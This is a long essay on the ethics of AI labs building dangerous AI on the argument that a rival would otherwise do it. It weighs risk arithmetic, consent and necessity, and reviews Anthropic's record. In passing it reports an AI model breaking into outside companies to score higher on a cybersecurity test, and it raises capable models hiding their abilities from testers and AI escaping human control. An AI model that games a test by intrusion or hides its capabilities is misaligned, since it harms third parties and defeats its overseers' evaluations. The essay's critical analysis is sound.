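As an illustration, let r be 30%, s 15%, q 0.3 and i zero. Then q(r − s) is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 percentage points, and building lowers the risk only if a is below that. If a is 2 points, the risk falls from 30% to 27.5%. Although the rival is twice as dangerous in this example, building would halve the risk to 15% only if the lab were certain to lead and sped nobody up.

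The result is sensitive to how safe the safer lab really is. Here only s changes:

| Chance of disaster if the safer lab leads (s) | Acceleration risk (a) at which building stops helping | Change in total risk if a is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 points | −4 points |
| 15% | 4.5 points | −2.5 points |
| 20% | 3 points | −1 point |
| 25% | 1.5 points | +0.5 points |
| 30% | 0 points | +2 points |

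If a rival's risk were between 15% and 25%, a lab that put its own risk at 15% when the true figure was 25% would think it was protecting people while it made things worse.

A lab can also set s too low by counting only its own system, because rivals don't stop work when somebody else takes the lead. If the lab's system carries a 15% risk, and a rival's system a few months later carries an independent 10%, then s is 1 − 0.85 × 0.9 = 23.5%. Building now helps only if a is below 0.3 × 6.5 = 1.95 points, so 2 points of acceleration would be just enough to make it harmful.

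### How much greater the averted harm must be

In the first example, building lowers the total risk by 2.5 points, which might be enough for a consequentialist. On the view McMahan describes, it also matters that the lab itself would create part of the remaining risk. There is a 0.3 × 15% = 4.5% chance that the lab takes the lead and causes a disaster, and its acceleration adds 2 points, so it creates 6.5 points of risk. It removes a 0.3 × 30% = 9% chance that the rival would have led and caused a disaster. The risk it averts is therefore only about 1.4 times the risk it creates, compared with twice if there were no acceleration.

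In *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022) consider a pedestrian who can divert a runaway trolley from several people onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one workman. They think that saving one life is certainly too little to justify killing him, and suggest that saving three might be enough. If the pedestrian had to push the workman into the trolley's path, and so use his death as a means, they suppose it might take saving 100. An AI disaster would be a side effect, so three is the fairer comparison, and it falls within the two to five times that 80,000 Hours guessed for side effects. To reach three to one with the other figures unchanged, the lab would have to cut its own risk to about 3%, against its rival's 30%.

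These thresholds are only illustrations, and there is good reason to doubt that they apply to AI labs. A lab that lowers the chance of extinction also protects the people it endangers, whereas the workman gains nothing when the trolley turns towards him. McMahan calls harming someone to spare that same person a greater harm the least controversial kind of case. If building dangerous AI is a case of this kind, a much smaller improvement in safety could make the risk proportionate.

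The model doesn't fit perfectly, because acceleration brings the danger forward and leaves some people worse off. A patient with a year to live has nothing to fear from a rival's system due in two years, but a system that arrives in eleven months could kill her, though it could also cure her. Eggert finds a similar difficulty in wars fought to rescue civilians. In *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention*, she questions whether people's prospect of benefiting is enough to justify harming them, partly because the idea is hard to apply to groups.

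Rodin adds limits on which benefits a lab may count in its favour. He imagines a surgeon who drives through the town centre at 200 miles per hour to keep a promise to be home by six. The surgeon reasons that if he kills a pedestrian, he can use the organs to save a patient. Rodin thinks this benefit can't offset the risk, because it would come from the harm and not from what the surgeon set out to do. If the surgeon were racing home to take his wife to perform an urgent operation, the life she would save could count. By the same principle, a lab may count the harm it prevents by leading, but not the chance that a small disaster of its own would frighten governments into regulating AI.

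How the threat arose also matters. Someone who provokes an attack so that he can kill the attacker doesn't have the usual right of self-defence, and Rodin thinks that responsibility for a threat also affects lesser-evil justifications. A lab whose progress made its rivals hurry has a weaker claim to be rescuing people from them.

### Risk without consent

Even if building is the better choice on every calculation, many people would still object that nobody may impose a 15% risk of death on others without their consent, including to save them from a higher one.

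In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine being in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström points out that this driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his company may be risking.

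A supporter of the safer-builder version would add a second, worse driver to the story. If the first driver refuses, the second will force the family into his own taxi and jump the bridge with a 30% chance of killing them, compared with 15% for the first driver. The family would surely choose the first driver, though they would much rather get out and walk.

The objection is too strong as an absolute rule. Suppose a river is about to flood a sleeping village, and an engineer can cut everyone's chance of drowning from 30% to 15% by opening a sluice that diverts the water. Hardly anyone would want her to wait until morning to ask for the villagers' consent. A ban on every unconsented risk would also rule out ordinary life. Häggström notes that crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914. *Probability, normalcy and the right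 against risk imposition* (2024) reports that many philosophers believe in a right not to be exposed to risk, but that attempts to say exactly what it involves run into notorious puzzles. It proposes distinguishing how probable a harm is from how far it would depart from the normal course of events. A disaster to which the developers themselves assign a 15% chance is hard to dismiss on either measure.

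There must be a limit to acceptable risk somewhere between crossing a street and jumping the bridge. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets his own limit at 2%, meaning that he would not halt AI development for a smaller chance of extinction. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because after 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive. Aaronson's limit applies to a choice between developing AI and halting it, so a lab that thinks halting is impossible could accept the limit and still build AI with a 15% risk of extinction. Its justification would then depend entirely on the claim that the rival's risk is worse.

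The engineer's choice is easier to justify than such a lab's for two reasons. She diverts a flood that is already on its way, whereas the lab creates a new danger to reduce another. She also has no time to ask the villagers, while AI companies have had years to ask the public.

The second advantage matters because what people would prefer is different from what they have agreed to. MacAskill's argument from what those at risk would ask for if they were well informed concerns only their preference, which is evidence about what is good for them. Consent changes what others may do to them, and McMahan lists it as a separate justification for harming someone who has "freely and rationally consented". A patient may refuse an operation that would halve her risk of dying. A surgeon who operates anyway, because she would have agreed if she were better informed, wrongs her even if she recovers. Doctors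 may act on a guess about a patient's wishes when she is unconscious, but not when they can ask her.

There is some evidence that AI companies don't ask the public how much risk it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates companies' safety policies, gave one developer 0% for how it decided what level of risk to tolerate. The raters found no evidence that it had asked the public or a regulator what would be acceptable. One company's score is weak evidence about the others, but a lab that wanted to rely on the public's preferences could at least find out what they were.

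Häggström argues that asking for each person's consent would not work. If everyone had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead, and without a veto, individuals could not opt out. He thinks companies instead need democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections fought largely over AI risk, and that so far they have nothing close to it.

Humanitarian intervention is a close parallel. In *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, Bowen holds that defenders need the consent of the people they defend only when the defence puts those same people at risk, as a safer lab does by building dangerous AI. A threatened population will rarely agree unanimously. Some philosophers, including McMahan, doubt that refusals matter in that case, because they would let some members of the group decide whether everyone in it is saved. Bowen replies that there must be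 some principle for combining people's answers. Bowen's view is more plausible for AI. If refusals counted only when everyone refused, a lab would never have to ask anybody, since its own employees could always consent.

None of this shows that a lab without consent must stop. An emergency can excuse the engineer from asking, and might also justify a lab in proceeding without consent. But if a lab could have asked and didn't, it can't treat a guess about what people would have said as permission.

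### The alternatives to building

In Uniacke's version of the trolley case, the pedestrian can't justify diverting the trolley towards one person if she could pull an emergency brake instead. Likewise, a lab can't justify building dangerous AI just by showing that this is better than leaving the field to its rival, because its founders and staff have other options. They could do safety research away from the frontier, or campaign for limits that apply to every developer.

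The illustrative figures show how good these alternatives would have to be. With 2 points of acceleration, building removes 2.5 points of risk. If the same people could instead do research that made any leading lab's system a tenth less dangerous, the rival's 30% would fall to 27%, a reduction of 3 points. Or suppose an enforceable limit on all labs would cut the risk from 30% to 5%. A campaign that raised the chance of such a limit by more than 10 percentage points would then reduce risk by more than building does, because 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. Nobody knows whether a campaign could do that, but a lab can't know that building is necessary until it has compared building with these alternatives.

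Labs can answer that the alternatives are too unreliable. Uniacke allows this kind of answer. To rescue children from a locked, overheated car, she would smash the window with somebody's valuable antique war club even if she had a screwdriver, because a screwdriver may not break toughened glass in time. But if a brick would work just as well, she would have to use the brick. A lab might say that a treaty, like the screwdriver, may not work in time, since governments are slow and the rival is only months behind.

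That is a reasonable argument for not relying on a treaty alone, but it doesn't excuse a lab from trying to get one. In another of Uniacke's examples, the driver with the expired licence has already called an ambulance and is wondering how long to wait for it. A lab that really saw building as a last resort would campaign for limits on everyone, including itself, while it built. Labs also say that being at the frontier gives them better models to study and more influence over politicians. If so, that influence belongs in i, and a lab should compare it with what the same people could achieve from outside, rather than assume they would achieve nothing there.

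Whether building passes McMahan's necessity test depends on how the lab describes its goal, because the test compares an act only with other means to the same end. If the goal is to keep a particular rival out of the lead, safety research at a university is no substitute for building. But labs defend themselves by appealing to the goal of reducing the chance that AI kills everyone, for which research and campaigning are obvious substitutes. The narrower goal wouldn't help them much anyway, because McMahan adds that an act may be wrong if the agent could achieve a different and much better end without sacrificing more.

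Whether building is necessary also depends on whose alternatives count. *Necessity and Other-Defence* contrasts two views. Suppose one person can stop an attacker only by killing her, while another can and will stop her by injuring her slightly. If necessity concerns only each person's own options, the first person may kill her. If its purpose is to spare people needless harm, whoever inflicts it, the first must let the second person stop her. The article defends the latter view, which would make building unnecessary if a government was going to restrain the rival by less dangerous means.

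The other rescuer has to be both willing and able to help, and a lab can seldom be sure that a government is either. The article accepts that a victim who can't know whether help will come may defend himself on the evidence he has, even if it turns out he didn't need to. A lab could claim the same permission, but a company with billions of dollars and the attention of ministers has some influence over whether governments act, while the victim in these examples can only guess what the bystander will do.

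A lab that has to build dangerous AI may still be building more advanced models than it needs to. Uniacke distinguishes whether force is necessary at all from whether that degree of force is necessary. If the main benefit of a safer lab is its research and its influence on rivals, it might get most of that from models slightly behind the best, while adding less to the race. If the main benefit is keeping the rival from leading, the lab has to be ahead, but a month's lead might work as well as a year's.

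### Who decides which lab is safer

A lab usually estimates for itself how dangerous it and its rivals are. The philosopher Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) describes how just war theory deals with a similar problem. The theory can forbid even the war with the best outcome if no competent authority has declared it, or if those who fight it lack a right intention. A private militia, for example, may not invade a neighbouring country merely because its commander calculates that fewer people would die.

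Some rescues don't require anyone's permission. A person who breaks a car window to save children trapped inside can see the children and risks only some property. But a lab that claims to be safer than its rivals is predicting how systems that don't exist yet will behave, and other people could die if it is wrong.

The history of the industry is a reason for caution about a developer's claim to be safer than its rivals. In Häggström's summary, DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim and distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI began because their founders distrusted OpenAI. Unless there is a tie, only one of the four can be the safest, and the others may have honestly misjudged how safe they would be.

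People who honestly overestimate how safe their lab would be are especially likely to found one, because those who judge themselves safer are the ones who go on to build. Suppose five groups consider founding a company, and none would be safer than the existing leader. If each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be safer, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

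A lab also can't simply measure its own risk. Häggström argues that the tests companies run on their models can't show that a powerful model is safe. No finite set of tests covers every situation the model will meet, and a capable model may hide what it can do. Staff also have to use the model to test it, so some of the danger comes before the results. Comparing two labs may be easier than measuring the risk of either, just as a passenger can tell which of two drivers is drunker without knowing either one's chance of crashing. But each lab knows its own precautions in detail and its rival's mostly from the outside.

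Häggström lists market incentives and a "we can handle it" culture among the likely reasons why companies carry on, but he stresses that explaining their conduct doesn't excuse it. A lab that stands to profit from building has a reason to overrate the rival's danger and its own chance of leading, and to underrate its own danger and its effect on the race. Small errors of this kind add up. In the illustrative case, the lab believed that building would cut the risk by 2.5 points. If the true figures were 27% for the rival, 18% for the lab, a 0.25 chance of leading and 3 points of added risk from speeding up the race, building would raise the risk by 3 − 0.25 × 9 = 0.75 points.

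A decision can be right even if the person making it profits from it. Surgeons are often right that a patient needs surgery, but the patient can get a second opinion from someone who won't be paid to operate. A lab could similarly show its evidence to people with no shares in any AI company and agree in advance to stop if they found the lab no safer than its rivals. These outsiders could also be wrong, but they would be less likely to err consistently towards building. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that a system's risk is small before they release it. Under the safer-builder version, a lab need only show that its risk is much smaller than the rival's, which is a weaker requirement.

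## Whether labs founded for safety have made AI development safer

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought they would be more careful than the companies they set out to compete with. The safer-builder form of premise 2 is that the outcome would be worse without such a lab. OpenAI is now almost eleven years old and Anthropic is five, which is long enough to check that claim against what the labs have done.

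### The race to the top

In November 2026, Amodei set out the theory that led to the founding of Anthropic. He argues that developers can change the chance that AI causes a disaster. In his view, the danger depends heavily on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, what safeguards they add and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He claims that a careful company can therefore make its own models less dangerous, and its rivals' models too, through what he calls the race to the top.

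A careful company can influence its rivals partly because they can copy the safety methods it publishes, and partly because they compete with it for staff. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and that publishing detailed analyses of risk helps the public oversee the industry.

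Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He says in a footnote that it could work even if Anthropic never led, although he thinks a leader has more influence. His theory therefore differs from Altman's hope in 2015 that someone other than Google would build advanced AI first. Amodei also admits that a leader speeds up the field, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

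The story about recruits is his most specific evidence, but he names neither the practices nor the companies, and he has an interest in believing it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise its safety practices because they expect Anthropic to enjoy hearing it. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about safety, though that mistake would still make them more careful for a while. So far the effect is only asserted, but recruiters at OpenAI or Google could confirm or deny it.

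### What became of OpenAI's claim about Google

Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, within six years of OpenAI's own founding. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Amodei disliked working together.

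OpenAI probably made Google hurry as well. Google had been developing similar language models for years without offering one as a public chatbot, but it announced one about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since Google already had the models, this is better evidence that OpenAI sped up Google's products than that it sped up Google's research.

None of this proves that the world would be safer if OpenAI had never existed. Without a serious competitor, Google might have become careless or kept its work secret until it was very advanced. But the 2015 plan was for OpenAI, rather than Google, to build advanced AI, and eleven years later Google is still at the frontier, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, which OpenAI dissidents founded. This suggests that a lab founded to replace a reckless one may end up working at the frontier alongside it.

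### Practices that may have spread

Safety frameworks look like the clearest case of imitation, though the timing doesn't establish that other companies copied Anthropic. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But outside evaluators who had helped Anthropic with the idea were also recommending it to other developers, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI and Google might have written similar documents anyway, perhaps later or in vaguer terms.

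California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, certainly affects Anthropic's rivals. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, it applies to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, so they have to obey it whatever they think of Anthropic. Amodei asserts that Anthropic made a difference to the law, saying it played a key role when supporting regulation was politically dangerous and argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. His claim is plausible, because legislators may listen more closely when a company asks them to regulate it. But other people also campaigned for the law, and nobody has shown that it would have failed without Anthropic.

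Anthropic's later lobbying could have undone some of this. In October 2026 journalists obtained a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A month later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

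The use of outside evaluators may be a more recent example of a spreading practice. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every lab give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with some evaluators. Amodei points out that the Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement sponsored by the White House, advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The order of events fits his theory well, but the evidence would be stronger if another lab had admitted evaluators and cited Anthropic's example as the reason.

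### Mythos and the delayed training run

Anthropic has also given up money or time to take precautions. Amodei says the company first had its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote in a post quoted in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026).

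The partners had about four months to find and repair weaknesses in their software before the general release. This was a real benefit even if no rival copied Anthropic, but only if somebody else was about to build such a model. Otherwise, Anthropic was protecting people from a danger it had created. Anthropic itself said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the danger was probably coming within the year. It is unknown how much sooner it came because of Anthropic's work, or whether any other company has since held back a model because Anthropic did.

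Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to work such as alignment. The transfer might matter more than the delay, which forecasters expect to postpone dangerous capabilities by only days. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said publicly that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety".

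OpenAI responded by echoing the call for guardrails, according to the headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. This is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI, which may only have been repeating itself. OpenAI had already argued in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Agreeing that everyone needs limits is also much easier than delaying a training run.

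OpenAI did pause its own training in the summer of 2026, for a different reason. Axios reports that Altman said a security breach had forced the pause, after an AI model broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. He called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally". If OpenAI delays another model next year, observers will therefore struggle to tell whether it is following Anthropic's example or reacting to a scare of its own.

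### From near the frontier to the front

Many people who followed Anthropic in its early years understood that it would stay close enough behind the leaders for its safety research to be relevant, but would not push the frontier forward. They still disagree about whether the company promised this or merely let them believe it. Staying behind clearly isn't the policy now. Amodei's remark about a lead of several months implies that Anthropic got ahead, and he defends being at the frontier as part of the strategy.

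He concedes that the race to the top works to some extent even for a lab that isn't in the lead, so he can't justify leading just by saying that rivals copy good practices. The extra influence Anthropic gains by leading has to outweigh the harm from the extra speed it adds to AI development. Mowshowitz thinks it doesn't, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for superintelligence. Someone who thinks those standards are nearly adequate could reasonably disagree. Nobody has measured either the extra influence or the extra speed.

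### The commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitments to slow down or stop, alone if necessary, when it could not give enough assurance that the risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

His statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be made safe is a much weaker promise than the old policy, which required the company to stop if it lacked good evidence that its models were safe enough. A company that doesn't know whether its next model is safe would have had to stop under the old policy but can carry on under the new promise.

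If Anthropic influences its rivals, they may copy its looser commitments as well as its stricter ones. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a vicious circle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further. This is a good reason to think the change matters outside Anthropic, but like most of the evidence in the company's favour, it is an argument about how rivals will behave, with no example yet of a rival that followed.

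Some people who worry about AI think Anthropic was right not to bind itself. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander criticises the view that an ethical company must stop unilaterally and raise awareness, whatever its rivals then do. If nobody can arrange a global pause, he would rather safety-minded companies stay ahead and use their lead for alignment research at the last moment, when they have very advanced AI to help them. A company that stopped too early would have lost its lead by then.

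In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied that this is an argument against the weakest kind of unilateral pause. He proposes that a company could stop training, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. Anthropic's old commitment was also conditional, but on the company's own evidence of safety rather than on what its rivals did. Even Alexander's plan works only if the leading company actually stops to use its lead, and he lists ensuring this among the plan's requirements. A promise from Anthropic to stop at the right moment is less credible now that it has withdrawn an earlier commitment.

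### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Amodei defended the whole record in October 2026, in a long post answering Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that seemed hard to square with its warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, gives both the list and the reply, which amount to this:

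| What Calvin criticised | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team, $500 billion in computing deals, Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | These are ordinary business and predate his call to pace the frontier |
| Dropping the unilateral commitments, and adding a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on internal use of models | The company needs flexibility |
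| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; and the draft federal bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei answered with his own list of nine decisions, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's. Besides SB 53 and the delay to Mythos, it included strict filters against biological weapons, a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, support for limits on chip exports, a dispute with the US Department of War and a gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He said rivals sometimes use the strictness of the biological filters as a selling point against Anthropic. If so, customers in that market are rewarding the laxer company, which is the opposite of a race to the top.

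Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these decisions, though he suspects that other considerations left it little choice in several of them. But how much a company gives up for a precaution is a poor measure of how much everyone else benefits. Giving away stock may be generous without making any AI system safer. The export limits are different because they may slow Chinese developers, but Anthropic could support them without leading the field.

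Amodei's answer to the first row is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic's ordinary business is building frontier AI, so calling the chips and computing deals ordinary doesn't show that they are harmless. Nor does it help that they came before his call for a slower pace, because his theory that Anthropic lowers the total risk goes back to the company's founding. He gives a better answer earlier in the post, where he says that much of what Calvin dislikes follows from trying to influence the industry from the frontier. On this view, the drawbacks of the computing deals are worth accepting for the sake of influence, and the disagreement is about how much influence Anthropic gets in return.

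### The critics of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

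The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Jeff McMahan, whose work on necessity bears directly on the safer-builder version. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said that the signatories disagree about almost everything else (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*).

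Such a broad coalition is good evidence that people with very different views find Anthropic's reputation for safety undeserved. It is weak evidence about the total risk, partly because Verdon presumably doesn't object to Anthropic for speeding up AI. More importantly, the safer-builder version of the argument requires only that a company be safer than whoever would have taken its place, which can be true even if the company isn't safe.

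Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. That could be true even if Anthropic reduces the overall risk. Suppose Anthropic has a 60% chance of leading and would then carry a 15% risk of catastrophe, while its rival has a 40% chance of leading and a 20% risk. Anthropic is then more likely than its rival to cause a catastrophe, at 9% against 8%, but only because it is more likely to lead. The total risk of 17% is still lower than the 20% if the rival were sure to lead, so Anthropic's involvement reduces the risk unless it adds three points or more by speeding up the race.

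An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to prove that careful development can make money and to get AI companies to compete on safety. Anthropic has shown that a company with a reputation for care can make money. But whether its rivals now compete on safety is disputed, and the spokesperson gave no example of a rival that does.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, criticized Anthropic's leaders more personally on the day of the flotation. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he wrote that he wasn't sure whether it could be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than others. But he was sure that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the situation that seems to make it necessary.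 He thinks Anthropic's leaders don't act as their stated views require. He cites a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

Soares's standard is demanding, but a lab that builds dangerous AI only as a last resort has to meet it. Amodei has since done the sort of thing Soares was asking for by proposing a law that would block developers from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. The criticism of the interview is still fair. Anthropic is supposed to make the industry safer partly by informing the public about the risks, and a vague answer on television reaches far more people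 than the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus.

CA23 (2026), the most detailed of the November critics, gives Anthropic more credit in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long LessWrong post. CA23 believes that the company's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, stop there to use up its lead on alignment research, and then gamble on a decisive step with the result. Amodei denies something close to this. CA23 thinks the plan is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month, but grants that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary ways, that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

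That last concession deserves some weight, since a critic of the company has little reason to flatter it. But the concession covers only "some" practices and is an informed guess.

### What evidence could settle the question

Nobody can observe how AI development would have gone since 2021 without Anthropic, but evidence from inside rival companies would do the most to narrow the disagreement. Altman's 2015 email became public through a lawsuit, and other lawsuits might produce messages showing that managers at Google or OpenAI adopted a safeguard because recruits kept mentioning Anthropic, or brought a training run forward because Anthropic was about to release a model. At present, almost everything on record is about what Anthropic did, and the claims about how its rivals responded come mostly from Anthropic.

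Anthropic's policy changes also provide a rough test of whether rivals copy it. If they do, rivals that made similar commitments to stop should be more likely to drop them after February 2026 than before. If they keep them, the commitments probably had other causes. The test would be more convincing for a practice that no government or outside group was promoting at the same time, but most of the well-known practices had such support.

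Researchers would then have to find out whether the copied practices make anyone safer. A rival might publish a framework like Anthropic's but ignore it when a deadline approaches. To learn whether the race to the top changes companies' conduct as well as their published policies, evaluators with real access to several labs could compare what each lab does when a model fails a test and how often it postpones a release as a result.

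Even with good measurements of both effects, it would be hard to weigh one against the other. Suppose Anthropic had got every rival to test its own models more thoroughly but had also brought dangerous AI forward by four months. The net effect on safety would depend on how much the extra tests catch and what people would have done with the four months. Experts who agreed on all the history could still disagree about both.

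We would learn little from waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Anthropic cut the total risk from 30% to 20% and that it made no difference. Humanity's survival is 80% likely on the first view and 70% likely on the second. If humanity survives, that person's confidence that Anthropic helped should rise from 50% to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%.

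## What happens when every developer relies on the argument

A developer who says that others would build AI anyway treats the others' decisions as fixed. But they are also choosing whether to build it, and many of them give the same reason. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, Anthropic's founders worried about OpenAI, and American companies now worry about China.

### A premise that makes itself true

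Imagine five labs, none of which wants to build dangerous AI for its own sake. Each would stop if all the others did, but keeps building as long as at least one other lab does. While all five are building, Premise 1 of the replaceability defence, that someone else will build it if I don't, is true for each of them, but only because the others rely on it as well. If all five stopped on the same day, none would have a reason to start again.

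Each lab can use the argument without reasoning in a circle, because it has good evidence about the other four. But the argument becomes circular when the whole industry uses it to explain why it is building something so dangerous. Each lab points to the others, so every lab's reason depends on another lab having one.

A small change to the example makes the premise false. Suppose one lab carries on only while it sees four others building, another needs to see three, a third needs two, and the last two need one each. All five are building, and it looks as if no single lab could stop the rest. But if one of the labs that need only one other stops, the lab that needed four sees only three and stops as well. The lab that needed three then sees only two and stops, and so on until nobody is building. While all five are building, neither the labs nor an outside observer could tell this case from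 the first one.

If even one developer would build regardless of what the others did, the others all have a reason that isn't circular. The zealot who wanted George's job would have done the research regardless, because he was keen on it for its own sake. A lab that uses this defence therefore needs evidence that at least one rival would carry on alone. Evidence that rivals are building isn't enough, because each may be building only because the others are.

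The same can happen between states. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that when a country races its rivals to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as able as the best people in every kind of mental work), it persuades them that mutual restraint isn't feasible and that they must race too. Racing could then become "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

People who argue that someone else would build it usually name China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China's government is racing to superintelligence, though they think it might start if it came to believe that America was. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies. Their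 evidence is China's public statements and behavior, and a government that was racing might hide it. Chinese companies are also building strong models, whatever their government intends. But American developers who cite China usually need the claim that China would race to superintelligence even if America stopped, which is much stronger than the claim that a Chinese company will build something similar.

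### Two games

Game theorists would describe the labs' situation with a small table of payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whatever the other side does. The first number in each cell is lab A's payoff and the second is lab B's, and only their order matters:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

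If B stops, A gets 4 by building and 3 by stopping. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 0 by stopping. So A builds either way. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each by both stopping.

In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, each side prefers to stop if the other stops:

| Assurance game | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
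| A builds | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still does better by building if B builds, but if B stops, A would rather stop too. So whether both are building or both have stopped, neither has a reason to change course alone.

The replaceability defence doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma well, though people often describe the AI race as one. In that game, B will build regardless of what A does. But A would also build if B stopped, because A prefers building alone (4) to neither lab building (3), so B's building is not A's reason. A lab that says it builds only because others will is claiming to have the preferences of the assurance game, in which each lab would rather stop if the other did.

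If every lab makes that claim sincerely, then all of them are in an assurance game. They could all stop, and would all prefer to, but they keep building because they doubt one another. This makes the defence much weaker. Each lab can no longer say that the others would build it anyway, only that it isn't sure enough they would stop, and it can do something about that uncertainty.

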